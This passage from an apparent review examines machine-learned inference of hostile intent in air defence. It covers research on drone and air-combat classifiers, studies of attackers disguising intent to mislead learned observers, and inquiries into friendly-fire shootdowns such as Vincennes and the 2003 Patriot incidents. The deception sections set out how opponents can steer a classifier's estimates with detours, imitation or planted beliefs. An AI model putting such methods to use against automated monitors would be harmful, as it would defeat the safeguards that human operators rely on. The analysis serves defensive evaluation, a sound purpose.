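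Even if the benefit is real, it may have little to do with intent. The policy without the module receives the enemies' current positions and velocities, but the prediction network also receives their recent movements. The improvement could come just from this record of how an enemy has been turning. Fu and Yang could test this by replacing the network with a simple formula that continues the enemy's current turn. The enemies also follow a fixed script, so their next move is easier to predict than an adaptive opponent's.

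*ML Prediction Models to Identify Novel Beyond Visual Range Tactics* (Li and Castor, 2026), a report from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, predicts the outcome of a whole fight. In its simulated engagements, autonomous programs fly two aircraft on each side. The work supports a US programme to develop autonomy for air combat beyond visual range, first on crewed F-16s and then on an uncrewed combat aircraft, according to DARPA's *AIR*.

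Li and Castor trained four kinds of model on 53 features, including the distance between aircraft, altitude, speed and missile availability. After one minute, an LSTM correctly predicted the winner 87.8% of the time. A model built from many decision trees had the best overall accuracy, at 91.7%, although it reached only 84.7% seven minutes into the fight. They also examined how well the models could predict tactical errors and novel game plans. Predicting a game plan is closer to inferring intent than predicting the winner is, and predicting errors could help developers improve the autonomous programs.

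An accuracy of 87.8% is less impressive if one side won most of the fights. If it won 80% of them, a program that always named that side would be right 80% of the time. The model may also use information that a pilot would not have in combat, such as how many missiles the enemy has left.

A pilot also can't learn how to win from a prediction of who will win. A side with more missiles left will probably win more often, but a pilot can't get more missiles halfway through a fight. The clearest use of such a prediction would be deciding when to withdraw. Researchers could test this by letting one side retreat whenever its estimated chance of winning fell below a threshold, and comparing its losses with those in fights without the prediction.

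### What simulated data and proxy labels can establish

Because purposes are unobservable, all these systems use a proxy, which is something measurable that stands in for what the researchers really want to know. The proxies are very different:

| System | What it estimates | Where the correct answer comes from | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bhutia and colleagues | Hostile, suspicious or non-hostile | Hand-written rules | Simulated |
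| Chen and colleagues | One of five missions | The program that flew the drone | Simulated |
| Liang and colleagues | Destination | Where the drone went | Simulated and real radar |
| Fu and Yang | Enemy's next position and heading | Where the enemy went | Simulated |
| Li and Castor | Winner of the fight | The recorded result | Simulated |

Anyone can check a predicted destination, next position or winner against what happened, but whether an aircraft was "suspicious" depends on who wrote the definition. That label can still be worth using as a proxy for intent if commanders agree with the rules that define it. They should then judge those rules, as well as how accurately a network reproduces them.

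High accuracy on simulated classes may also mean only that the simulation's author made the classes easy to tell apart. Bayizere built a network that sorts simulated drone flights into six classes, from delivery and photography to attack, and it was right 94.9% of the time on 30-second stretches of flight. But a simple baseline using eight summary statistics of each flight reached 89.9% on the same stretches, and up to 100% on whole flights. A second network, for analysing swarms, scored 98.5%, slightly worse than its simple baseline at 99.5%. The networks had a real advantage over the baselines when the observations became noisier.

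The first version of the same paper, written when the software was only a design, gave a typical error of 6.8 metres for predicting a drone's position 30 seconds ahead. When Bayizere finished and tested the software, the error was 91.5 metres, still in simulation.

Bad results in simulation are more informative than good ones. A system that recognises only 24% of probes when it has perfect tracking and knows which area to protect is unlikely to do better with a real radar and an unfamiliar opponent, unless more varied training solves the problem. A good result shows only that the movements contain enough information to separate the simulated classes. Real opponents with different purposes may not move as differently as the simulated ones, and the result doesn't establish how common each purpose is. Simulations are also useful for comparing methods, if each method receives the same information.

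Researchers could get better labels from real flights without waiting for a war. Bayizere aims to collect more than 500 labelled flights with Rwanda's civil aviation authority. The value of the labels would depend largely on the pilots' instructions. If the organisers tell them to fly a typical surveillance pattern, the labels will again describe patterns. If they give each pilot a sealed objective, such as photographing a building or getting within 50 metres of it, and let him choose how to achieve it, the labels will record what he was trying to do. The organisers should also tell some pilots to look harmless for as long as possible.

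## Opponents that disguise their intent

Telling a pilot to look harmless in an experiment is a mild test of intent inference, because a real opponent has his own reason to look harmless. If a defender chooses his manoeuvre based on an estimate of the attackers' tactic, the attackers gain by steering that estimate to their advantage.

Deception is a different problem from sensor noise. A noisy sensor's errors don't depend on what the defender does with the readings, and many of them cancel out over a longer observation window. A deceptive opponent's false signals all support the conclusion he wants the defender to draw, and he can try to induce the most harmful mistake. In the loss table used earlier, a defender who mistook a coordinated swarm for an uncoordinated one would lose eight craft instead of two.

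Waltzman and Szayna (2019), in *First, Manage Security Threats to Machine Learning*, pointed out that misleading inputs are enough to deceive a machine-learning system, so an opponent doesn't need access to the defender's computers. They cited an experiment in which rotating a revolver in a scene led a vision system to label it a mousetrap. Attackers control the input to a tactic classifier because that input is their own movement.

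Suppose, using invented figures, that drone attacks and surveillance flights are equally common, and that 80% of surveillance flights and 10% of attacks begin by circling the site. A classifier trained on these flights gives a circling drone an 11% chance of being an attacker. If the attackers learn this and 80% of them circle first, the true chance rises to 50%, but the classifier's output is still 11%. The opponent has deliberately caused a distribution shift, which makes the estimate wrong even though the radar and the network are working as designed.

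### Imitation, ambiguity and planted beliefs

An opponent can imitate a different kind of opponent. In *Deception in Asymmetric Information Homicidal Chauffeur Game* (2025), an evader flees a pursuer who doesn't know the evader's top speed. The evader first moves as a slower one would, then switches to full speed when it has to. In the simulated example, a pursuer who knew the evader's speed caught it in 17 seconds, and the deception delayed capture by about 3 seconds.

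*Deception in Reach-Avoid Game with Unknown Heterogeneous Attackers Speed Information* (Wu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) studies a single defender who must decide which of two attackers to intercept first. The best order depends on how fast each attacker can fly. By flying slower than they can, the attackers can lead the defender to choose the wrong order and catch fewer of them than if he had known their speeds. This works because the defender can infer only a lower limit on a drone's capability from its track. The deception succeeds only from certain starting positions, although these were widespread in the numerical examples.

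An attacker can also hide its intent by being ambiguous, without making the defender believe anything false. A drone that flies midway between two power stations could be heading for either, and the defender may not find out which until it is too late to protect either. *Asymmetric-Information Resource Allocation Games* (2026) gives an example with the roles reversed, in which a defender randomises where he puts his resources. When the attacker has to choose a route, the attacker considers one possibility 53% likely and the other 47%, and has no reason to prefer any move.

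An opponent can also plant a specific false belief, for example that the northern power station is the target, so that the interceptors go north. Imitation and decoys are two ways to do this. A planted belief is harder for the defender to notice than ambiguity. A well-calibrated classifier should output probabilities near 50% for an ambiguous track, so the defender can see the need to hedge, but a successful deception makes the classifier confident in the wrong target.

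### An observer that learns between encounters

A disguise that works once may fail when repeated. *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) simulates a vehicle that repeatedly crosses a map to one of five possible goals while a neural network estimates which one. The maps are grids of 49 by 49 or 100 by 100 squares with obstacles. The network is initially trained only on sincere trips, which take the shortest path. In each round, it receives the first 40% to 60% of the path and gives a probability for each goal. Afterwards it receives the full path and the true goal, and adjusts its settings. The vehicle's program receives the network's probabilities. The researchers ran the simulation 100 times, for 400 rounds each time.

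They measured deception mainly by the probability that the network gave to the true goal, where 20% is no better than guessing. They also counted the steps remaining after the last point at which the true goal was not the clear favourite. Path cost is the length of the path divided by the length of the shortest possible path, so a path of 60 squares has a path cost of 1.2 if the shortest is 50.

Deceivers with a fixed method did well at first, because the network had been trained on little deception. Their advantage shrank steadily, and by the last round the network identified their goals early in the trip. A deceiver that updated its behaviour after every round also lost ground, because each update was based on the previous round's network. The researchers' own method, DeMP, also adjusts how the deceiver will adapt in later rounds, and does so every two rounds. It kept the probability the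 network assigned to the true goal lowest throughout, though its paths were slightly longer.

The researchers then added pirates that chase the vehicle by heading for the goal to which the network assigns the highest probability. They tested each deceiver after 50, 200 and 400 rounds of learning. As the observer learned, the capture rate rose for every deceiver, including DeMP, although DeMP's was always the lowest and rose most slowly.

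It is less clear why DeMP did better. Cao and colleagues offer a proof that DeMP anticipates how the observer will learn, but to save computing time they ran a simplified version that seems to leave out the relevant terms. DeMP's paths also became more varied over time, while the simpler learner's stayed clustered, and that variety alone may explain much of the advantage.

Both sides also received information that real enemies rarely have. A real attacker might guess what the defender believed from where the interceptors went, but he wouldn't see a list of probabilities. A real defender learns the true target of a drone that gets through, but often not of one he shoots down early. But the network made only one small adjustment per round, so a defender who retrained his classifier on every recorded attack might catch up faster.

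### Observers that infer rewards or test hypotheses

Inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes that the observed behaviour is a reasonably sincere attempt to earn some reward. Kim, Benvenuti and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Sequential Decision-Making via Regularized Policy Optimization*, exploit this assumption in a simulated computer network with five agents, some real and the rest decoys. An adversary watches how the agents respond to attacks, infers their rewards, and attacks the one that seems most important. To deceive the adversary, the defender's program controls the agents so as to maximise their reward plus a bonus for deception. The researchers varied the weight of this bonus.

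The table gives results for the weakest setting at which each form of deception worked, against an adversary that uses a neural network to infer the rewards. Each form has two scenarios with different mixes of agents.

| What the adversary should conclude | Runs in which it chose a real agent | Share of the best possible reward |
|---|---|---|
| The truth (no deception) | 99–100 of 100 | 100% |
| Anything false | 0 of 100 | 98.0–99.1% |
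| That chosen decoys are real | 0 of 100 | 99.9% or more |
| That real agents and decoys are equally important | 34–36 of 100 | Above 99.9% |

These results seem alarming for anyone who relies on inferred rewards, but the program gave up little reward partly because of how the experiment was designed. The decoys earn only 1% as much reward as the real agents, so the program loses almost nothing by making them behave oddly. Stronger deception also did not always work better. At one much higher setting, the adversary found the real agent in 42 of 100 runs. The adversary also took all behaviour at face value, and Kim and colleagues leave adversaries that expect deception to future work. An adversary that knew about the decoys might learn to distrust whichever agent looked most important.

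Zhou, Ralston and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Decision-Making in Partially Observable Multi-Agent Systems*, found a much higher price. In their model, one team has to keep close to a planned speed while an observer watches its position. The team assumes that the observer is using a sequential hypothesis test, which adds up evidence for one explanation over another as observations arrive:

evidence = sum of log(probability of the observation if A is true / probability if B is true)

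Explanation A is that the team has chosen its position to fit some other pattern, as a false lead. Explanation B is that the team is simply doing its job. Adding up the log-likelihood ratios of the observations gives a total that favours A if it is positive and B if it is negative. If every observation is twice as likely under A as under B, ten of them raise the odds in favour of A about a thousandfold.

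The team accepts worse performance at its job in order to shift the evidence towards the false lead. Over 10,000 simulated paths, the average performance penalty quadrupled, from 0.33 with no misdirection to 1.32 at the strongest setting tested. The average evidence rose from about −97 to −70, still overwhelmingly against the false lead, so such an observer would have no reason to change his mind. The model allows misdirection about eight times as strong, at which point the team would follow the false pattern exactly and the evidence would favour it, but the team would presumably do its job even less well.

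Zhou and colleagues also let the observer respond. When the observer had agents inside the team who could report its chosen pattern and secretly alter it, the misdirection nearly vanished after two rounds. A defender with just a radar can't do this, and the method works only while the team keeps accepting the altered pattern.

### What disguise costs the attacker

The two studies probably differ so much on what a side gives up to deceive its opponent because of who does the deceiving. Kim and colleagues' program can leave much of the deception to decoys that have little else to do, while Zhou and colleagues' team has to mislead the observer and do its job with the same movements. An attacking swarm could be in either position, depending on whether it includes cheap decoy drones.

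For an attacker without decoys, the extra distance it must fly to disguise its intent depends heavily on how long the disguise has to last. In the simulated engagements of Peltier and colleagues, the attackers cover about 11 of the 57 units between the swarms during the first 20 steps. An attacker that flew 30 degrees off course for 11 units, then turned towards a stationary target, would lengthen its flight by only about 3%. If it stayed off course for 40 units, its flight would be 23% longer. A short observation window gives the defender an early answer, but the attacker can falsify that answer with a small detour.

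A swarm also has to coordinate its disguise. Attackers that divide targets among themselves could pass for Greedy ones by bunching up at first, but they would all have to do so convincingly and then separate in time to reach their real targets. Attackers with no way to divide up targets would find the reverse disguise harder. These difficulties are plausible, but Peltier and colleagues didn't simulate disguised attackers, so their experiments don't show how large they would be.

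Attackers also gain nothing from a disguise that leaves the defender's decision unchanged, so disguise poses little threat to a defender whose best manoeuvre is the same against every tactic. *Asymmetric-Information Resource Allocation Games* warns that a player who pursues deception for its own sake can perform worse.

### Training against deceivers

Engineers can train a system on attackers who try to look harmless. Shen and How (2019), in *Active Perception in Adversarial Scenarios using Maximum Entropy Deep Reinforcement Learning*, did this for a simulated checkpoint. Someone approaches from 12 units away, and over ten rounds the system can give a hand signal, use a loudspeaker or fire a flare. The person either stops or keeps coming. Harmless people stop 60% of the time for a hand signal, 75% for a loudspeaker and 90% for a flare. The system incurs a penalty for disturbing them, which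 is largest for the flare. The system acts partly to gain information, as when defenders are moved to expose a swarm's tactic.

The simulated attackers in training balance getting closer against imitating harmless people, and they vary in how rational and deceptive they are. The system learns to choose its actions partly at random, so that an attacker can't easily predict them. Shen and How tested it on two kinds of attacker that were not used in training. One learned from experience and could see the system's level of suspicion. The other followed a handwritten rule, stopping whenever suspicion exceeded a threshold and otherwise moving forward. They compared the system with a planning method that also allowed for uncertainty about attackers but always chose the same action in the same situation.

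The trained system did only slightly better than the planner against the learning attacker, but it was much better at identifying the threat when the attacker was handwritten. However, the handwritten attacker always keeps approaching after a flare is fired, which a harmless person does only 10% of the time. The planner never fired a flare, so it never saw this clue. Part of the large gain therefore comes from how the researchers wrote that attacker. The experiment also doesn't separate the benefit of training on varied attackers from the benefit of being unpredictable.

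This evidence and the results from Cao and colleagues' learning observer support training against deceivers, but so far only in simple simulations. Neither study shows that training on known disguises protects against a clever new one, and the small gain against the learning attacker is a reason for some caution.

### Manoeuvres that work whichever tactic is true

A defender can also choose a manoeuvre that turns out acceptably whatever the opponent is doing. Rostobaya, Berneburg and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Path Planning*, derive such a rule for an attacker heading for one of two sites. Each minute the attacker travels, the defender gets one more unit of defence, which he must place at one site and can't move later. Both sides know which site is the likelier target. The defender's rule is

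chance of defending the likelier site = new progress towards it / time taken

"New progress" is how much closer the attacker is than at any earlier point. If a two-minute leg brings him 1.5 minutes closer, the defender puts those two units at the likelier site with 75% probability, or 1.5 units on average. If the attacker makes no new progress, the defender puts the units at the other site.

Disguise gains nothing for an attacker whose real target is the likelier site, because he must still cover at least the full distance to it. If the site is 10 minutes away, it will receive at least 10 units on average, which is as many as it would have received if the defender had known the target from the start and the attacker had taken the shortest route.

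The less likely site has no such guarantee. Under the same rule, it receives on average the length of the attacker's route minus his progress towards the more likely site, so a feint helps the attacker only if it brings him closer to the more likely site by more than it lengthens his route. Suppose his true target is the less likely site, eight minutes away by a direct route that brings him no closer to the other. A feint that lengthens the trip to nine minutes but brings him three minutes closer to the more likely site leaves his target with six units instead of eight.

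Rostobaya and colleagues prove the guarantee and report that their strategies did better in numerical experiments than methods that plan for only one side. The proof assumes exactly two sites, perfect tracking and an agreed estimate of how likely each site is to be the target. A real attacker may well choose the site that the defender considers unlikely.

The same idea can protect a defender against a disguised swarm. In the earlier loss table, a defender who chose manoeuvre A a quarter of the time and the hedge otherwise would lose an average of 3.5 craft against either kind of swarm, so attackers would gain nothing by imitating the other kind. But a defender who always did this would also lose all the craft that an accurate classifier could save against opponents that don't disguise their intent.

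Pareschi (2026), in *Analytic Abduction*, argues that an adversary who can predict how an analyst reasons can exploit a premature conclusion. Software should therefore withhold its conclusion and present the competing explanations, with the evidence that would decide between them, until one explanation passes a threshold set by the stakes. The argument is conceptual and illustrated with cyber attacks. The approach suits a defender with hours to think better than one with seconds, because an attacker whose intent is ambiguous wants the defender to wait. A ship's defender can wait to judge which tactic the attacker is using only if he already has a manoeuvre that works against both.

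### What accuracy on sincere opponents measures

A classifier trained and tested only on sincere opponents may score 97%, but that says little about an opponent who knows of it. If *s* is the share of opponents who disguise their tactic and *a* is the accuracy against them, then

overall accuracy = (1 − s) × 97% + s × a

If 30% of opponents disguise their tactic and the classifier is right about only 10% of those, overall accuracy falls to about 71%. Testing on more opponents who don't disguise their tactics can't measure how often others will, or how often the classifier will be right when they do. Opponents influence both rates, and they are likely to use disguise most when it works best. Confidence thresholds and checks for unfamiliar tracks won't catch a good imitation of another tactic.

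The classifier may still be useful against opponents who don't know about it or can't disguise their intent. Some of its evidence, such as high speed, is also harder to fake. A defender could give more weight to behaviour that an opponent with a different intent would find hard to copy.

Researchers could measure the weakness. Waltzman and Szayna recommended "red teaming", in which people attack their own side's system to find its flaws. To test the swarm classifiers, researchers could give a red team access to the network and let it lengthen the attackers' flights by up to 3%, 10% or 25%. The classifiers' accuracy at each limit would show a defender how much an opponent must lengthen its flights to mislead him.

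## Aircraft shot down after their intent was misread

Unlike an opponent who disguises his intent, the crews of the aircraft in the following cases were not trying to mislead anyone. One aircraft was an airliner and the others were friendly jets. In most cases, the people who shot them down clearly took them for attackers. Official inquiries into three of the cases show in unusual detail how a wrong estimate arose and why nobody corrected it in time.

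None of the published findings mentions a learned classifier, so the cases are evidence about crews, procedures and older software, and can't show how accurate a modern network would be. They do show where the process from sensor to decision failed, and therefore whether a learned estimate of intent could have made a difference.

### USS Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser Vincennes fired two missiles at Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus on a routine flight from Bandar Abbas in Iran to Dubai. All 290 people on board died. The US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) contains the findings of Rear Admiral William Fogarty, with comments by two of his superiors, General George Crist and Admiral William Crowe. The ship's Aegis combat system, which combines radar with computers and displays,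 had recorded the whole flight, so Fogarty could compare the crew's reports with the data on their consoles.

The crew had reasons to expect an attack. Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, an airfield that airliners also used, and intelligence had warned of an attack around the Fourth of July. When the airliner took off, 27 minutes late, the Vincennes was already in a gun battle with Iranian small boats. According to ADST's *USS Vincennes Shoots Down Iran Air Flight 655* (2014), the ship had pursued the boats into Iranian territorial waters. One of the ship's guns jammed, and a sharp turn at 30 knots threw books and equipment to the floor of the room where the crew was tracking the aircraft.

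Times in the table are UTC and distances are in nautical miles.

| Time | What the ship's system recorded | What the crew reported or did |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | Aircraft 47 miles away, sending a civilian code | Labelled it "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 06:50 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet, civilian code only | Reported a military code that Iranian F-14s used |
| 06:51 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | Told headquarters they would fire on an F-14 at 20 miles unless it turned away |
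| 06:52 | 20 miles, about 10,000 feet | Held fire |
| 06:53 | 16 miles, 11,230 feet | Began to report falling altitude soon afterwards |
| 06:54 | 10 miles, 12,950 feet | Fired two missiles |

The missiles hit the airliner at 13,500 feet. It had climbed steadily since take-off.

The mistaken identification came from Identification Friend or Foe (IFF), a system in which an aircraft's transponder answers a coded radio signal. The identification supervisor selected the airliner on his console as it left Bandar Abbas. A separate indicator showed him replies from one area, which didn't move with the selected aircraft and stayed near the airfield for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew on. Fogarty concluded that the supervisor had wrongly attributed a military reply to the airliner. The reply could have come from a military aircraft on the ground, since atmospheric conditions that day carried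 radio signals unusually far.

The crew then tagged the aircraft as an F-14 on a large shared display. Another operator challenged the aircraft's transponder again and received only the civilian code. The main system never linked a military code to the airliner, but the F-14 tag stayed on the display. One officer stood up and called out that the aircraft might be commercial, and the captain raised his hand to show that he had heard.

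Even without the tag, the crew would have started by assuming the aircraft was hostile. According to the U.S. Department of Defense report, American ships in the region had standing guidance to label every track from Iran "unknown, assumed enemy", and Crist later ordered the guidance corrected. Crowe argued that the captain would have had to treat a track with that label much as he treated the F-14.

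### Why the crew reported a descent

The false reports of descent came mainly from one console operator, the tactical information coordinator, whose display showed the aircraft climbing. The captain's adviser on air defence passed the reports on without looking at the display in front of him. He later said he had "no reason to doubt" the people reporting to him. The large shared display the captain used didn't show altitude.

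Fogarty asked two Navy medical specialists, one of them a psychiatrist, to help explain this. They suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which someone convinced that something is happening will unconsciously distort or reject information that doesn't fit. The operator was sure that an F-14 was attacking, and an attacking fighter would probably descend. Fogarty accepted that this may have played a major role.

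But he also considered a simpler explanation, that the operator may have called out only the range, which listeners took for altitude, or confused the two numbers on his display. The reported rate of descent fits this explanation well. According to Crist, it was 1,000 feet per mile, which a listener would infer from hearing ranges of 12, 11 and 10 miles as altitudes of 12,000, 11,000 and 10,000 feet. The operator recalled an altitude of 10,000 feet at a range of 10 miles.

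This explanation doesn't account for several other crew members' memories of an altitude of about 7,800 feet. Fogarty traced one of these memories to the airliner's altitude 33 seconds after the missile hit, when it was falling. Crowe concluded that the investigation had failed to reconcile the reports with the data. Scenario fulfilment is therefore a plausible but unproven hypothesis about the crew.

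Crowe and Crist also disagreed about how much the false reports of descent mattered. Crowe thought they were unlikely to have settled the issue, while Crist thought that the last one "may have been pivotal". The captain announced his intention to fire at 06:51, when the altitude reports were still correct, which supports Crowe's view. But the captain then let the aircraft pass the 20-mile mark and fired only after hearing that it was descending. The F-14 label probably led him to prepare to fire, and the descent reports may have removed his last reason for waiting.

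### Evidence that fitted an airliner equally well

Many of the captain's other reasons were true. The aircraft was approaching his ship and gaining speed, had not answered repeated warnings, and was three to four miles from the centre of the air route. But his ship was only one mile from the centre of that route when he fired, so almost any airliner flying from Bandar Abbas to Dubai would have approached it. Airliners also gain speed as they climb.

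The pilot's silence was also weak evidence of hostile intent. Fogarty thought that the pilot was probably too busy after take-off to monitor the emergency frequency. Even if he was listening, he might not have realised the warnings were for him, because they didn't make clear which aircraft they addressed. Complying with a warning could also be dangerous. On 8 June, a British Airways flight had turned as another American warship directed and immediately had a near miss with a second civilian aircraft.

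Evidence should hardly change the estimate, however much of it there is, if an airliner and an attacking fighter are about equally likely to produce it. The civilian code was not decisive either, because Iranian military aircraft sometimes used such codes and followed commercial air routes. But ten airliners were due to leave Bandar Abbas that day, and this aircraft was following a published route about half an hour after one of them should have left, so the most common explanation, that it was an airliner, deserved more weight than it received.

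About 18 miles away, crew members on the frigate Sides saw the civilian code and the rising altitude, and two of them recalled concluding that it was a regular passenger flight. The captain of the Sides judged that the aircraft was no threat, partly because the F-14 had limited ability to attack ships. He apparently accepted the wrong identification but still didn't infer an attack. The comparison is not entirely fair to the Vincennes, since the aircraft was not heading for the Sides and the Sides was not in a gun battle.

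The radar worked, but the crew misclassified the aircraft, inferred from that classification that it was attacking, and reported the wrong altitude. The captain fired about three minutes and 40 seconds after first learning of a possible threat. Fogarty wrote that the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the data from the ship's system.

A learned estimate based on the recorded data would therefore probably have helped by contradicting the crew in the last minute. But Crowe proposed a much simpler aid, a label reading "ascending" or "descending" on the shared display. A classifier could also have made things worse by using the F-14 tag as an input. The system of Bhutia and colleagues, whose simulated airliners are unrealistically slow, might well have misclassified this one as a fighter. Software that estimates destinations could have correctly calculated that the aircraft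 was heading close to the ship, which would have increased the crew's alarm.

### Patriot batteries in Iraq

During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 in separate incidents, killing three aircrew in total. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, examined the Patriot's performance and published a short summary of its classified report.

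In these cases, the Patriot system itself wrongly classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on a radar's transmissions, and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. These labels describe types of object, but they leave almost nothing to infer about intent, because a missile flying at a radar is attacking it. A crew that accepts the classification has also accepted that it is under attack. The classification also determined what the crew could do, because the Patriots had no general air-defence role in this war but were allowed to defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles.

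One of the three main shortcomings the board identified was the military IFF system. It performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, so the Patriots often lacked the most direct evidence that an aircraft was friendly. Another was that the batteries had weak links to other radars and sometimes even to their own headquarters. A battery could be "very much alone", in the board's words, and unable to compare its classification with anyone else's.

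The third shortcoming was that the system operated largely automatically and the Army had trained its operators to trust the software. The board considered this design necessary against heavy missile attacks, but Iraq fired few missiles. The Patriots engaged nine in 30 days, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, a ratio of more than 4,000 friendly flights to each missile engaged.

When real targets are that rare, even a very low error rate can make many of the warnings false. The Patriots fired at nine missiles and two friendly aircraft. That is only about one mistaken engagement per 20,000 sorties, but nearly a fifth of their targets were friendly. (The comparison is rough, because some flights never came near a Patriot and others passed several.)

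SpaceNews reported that the findings showed the Patriots had been given too much autonomy. This fairly summarizes part of the report, since the board wanted operators to have more control. But an operator needs a reason to override the software, and the faulty IFF and missing connections deprived him of the best reasons. The automatic design also had a good record against its intended targets. Eight of the nine missile interceptions definitely succeeded, the ninth probably did, and no missile that the Patriots engaged caused damage or deaths.

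In a third incident, a Patriot battery mistakenly tracked an American fighter, and the pilot bombed the battery's radar, according to Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths*. The Defense Science Board attributes the strike to the belief that the battery was an enemy one. The pilot had correctly recognized that a missile system was tracking him but misidentified which side it belonged to.

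It is hard to estimate whether a learned classifier would have saved the two aircraft. Trained on enough tracks of returning jets, it might well have distinguished a Tornado from a missile more reliably than the Patriot's software did. However, it would have relied on the same radar and faulty IFF, and operators trained to trust it would presumably have accepted its mistakes too. Better connections to other radars would probably have helped more, because a track followed since takeoff would have been much stronger evidence than the last few seconds of flight. The board warned that there was often too little data to determine the exact causes.

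### USS Gettysburg and the returning jets

In the Red Sea on the night of 21–22 December 2024, the US cruiser Gettysburg fired two missiles at two American F/A-18 Super Hornets returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman. The first jet's crew ejected before the missile hit. The second missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the other jet. The ship targeted a third jet but didn't fire. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) and TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quote extensively from the Navy's 152-page investigation.

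The Houthis, an armed group in Yemen, had fired drones and cruise missiles at the carrier and its escorts that night. The Gettysburg's crew believed all friendly aircraft had landed. They tagged the two jets as "unknown" and then mistook them for anti-ship cruise missiles.

Several systems that could have corrected the crew's mistake were not working properly. The Gettysburg's IFF failed intermittently, and the crew on duty didn't know. A data network that lets ships and aircraft share their positions had been down for about three hours that evening. An airborne radar plane overhead had radar problems, and the Gettysburg had reduced its own radar coverage while a helicopter landed. The ship had also spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the rest of the group.

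The belief that all friendly aircraft had landed put the assumed base rate of friendly aircraft close to zero, so even good evidence that an aircraft was friendly would have carried little weight. A classifier given that base rate would make the same mistake.

The faulty IFF had a similar effect. If a working system gets no reply from 1% of friendly aircraft and never gets one from a missile, a missile is 100 times as likely as a friendly aircraft to give no reply. If faults stop half of all friendly aircraft from replying, a missile is only twice as likely to give no reply. The investigators blamed "expectation and false belief" that the IFF and the data network were working. A neural network trained on data from working equipment would give too much weight to a missing reply in the same way, unless it also received information about the equipment's condition.

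The investigators judged the captain of the Gettysburg much more harshly than Fogarty judged the captain of the Vincennes, who Fogarty thought had acted prudently on the information he had. They considered everything available to the Gettysburg's captain and found his decision "neither responsible nor prudent", partly because he could have understood and reduced the problems with the equipment and crew beforehand. According to The Washington Times (2025), the investigation found that "multiple data points" should have shown that the aircraft were friendly.

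Communication also failed. After a radio call of "Stop shooting at us", the battle watch captain did not order a cease-fire for almost five minutes. The Gettysburg fired both missiles within about two minutes, so a faster order might have prevented the second launch but was very unlikely to have saved the first jet.

The Navy's public summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (U.S. Fleet Forces Command, 2025), attributes the shootdown to too little joint training, a lack of cohesion and a crew that did not challenge the mistake forcefully enough. It doesn't mention the equipment, but officers told reporters that the IFF software problem affected ships across the fleet and that the Navy had spent more than $55 million since the incident correcting faults in the Aegis system. Someone who read only the summary might conclude that people had misread good data,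 as on the Vincennes.

A machine-learned estimate of intent might have helped somewhat. Both jets were approaching the carrier to land, and software trained on thousands of such approaches might have recognised the pattern, although a missile aimed at the carrier would also fly towards it. A reliable list of the aircraft still in the air would probably have been more useful, and would not have required inferring intent.

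### The losses of 2026

Much less is known about the two most recent cases. Shortly after 11 p.m. US Eastern time on March 1, 2026, during the war with Iran, Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three American F-15E fighters, according to a US Central Command statement quoted in JNS's *Kuwait shot US pilots down in ‘apparent friendly fire,’ American military says* (2026). Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones were attacking at the time. All six crew members ejected safely. Kuwait acknowledged the incident. In the statement, Central Command mentioned an investigation but did not explain the mistake.

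The Wall Street Journal later reported that a Kuwaiti F/A-18 had fired three missiles at the jets after they appeared on local radar, according to Israel National News. This is a press report, not an official finding. Its accuracy matters because a pilot has different information from a missile battery crew and may, for instance, be able to see the other jet. The accounts also include no information on whether IFF was working or whether the Kuwaitis knew where American aircraft would be flying.

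On December 4, 2026, the US Air Force lost an F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz. Toropin (2026), in *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East*, reported that Central Command attributed the loss to "incorrect targeting" by another American aircraft, after Iran had launched drones and missiles at shipping and American forces. The pilot ejected and was in good condition. An anonymous official confirmed that American forces had fired on the F-16, but the full investigation was not finished.

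The Pentagon has adopted "incorrect targeting" as its general replacement for "friendly fire", so the phrase doesn't show which mistake the other crew made. They may have taken the F-16 for an Iranian aircraft, or they may have fired at a drone and hit the F-16 instead. An estimate of the F-16's intent might have helped in the first case but would not have helped in the second.

First accounts of such incidents can be badly wrong. After the Vincennes shootdown, Crowe announced that the aircraft had been diving at more than 500 miles an hour outside its normal air corridor. The Los Angeles Times article *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* describes how Fogarty's investigation contradicted him on the aircraft's speed, altitude and route. Using either of the 2026 cases as an argument for or against machine inference would therefore be premature.

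### Misread data and trusted labels

The Vincennes case is the best argument here for machine help. The ship's computers had the correct altitude and code, and people under extreme stress made the mistakes. A holiday weekend or a jammed gun doesn't make software more likely to judge an aircraft hostile. Software would have continued to show that the aircraft was climbing, which might have given the captain a reason to wait.

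The Patriot case supports the opposite conclusion, because the software misclassified the aircraft and operators who had been trained to trust it did not override it. A better classifier would make such errors rarer, but it might also make operators more willing to accept those that remain. Experiments on automation bias can test for this effect.

The Vincennes crew also trusted a wrong label. Once "F-14" appeared on the shared display, it looked like a fact, although it came from a momentary reply that never recurred. The indicator's design had made the original mistake easy. A display that read "F-14, based on one reply four minutes ago" would have shown how weak the evidence was. Designers of learned classifiers could likewise show the evidence behind an estimate and how old it is.

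These mistakes were also mostly about the identity of the aircraft. Iraq had no Tornados or F/A-18s, the Houthis had no Super Hornets, and Iran flies neither F-15s nor F-16s. If the defenders had known the aircraft's type, they would not have needed to infer its intent. Type was slightly less decisive for the Vincennes, because the crew had heard warnings of suicide attacks and Fogarty thought that even an airliner could carry one out. But a captain who knew the aircraft was a scheduled passenger flight would surely have held fire. Better recognition of aircraft types would therefore probably have prevented more of these deaths than better inference of intent, provided the sensors could tell the types apart. The Vincennes's radar could not distinguish a large aircraft from a small one.

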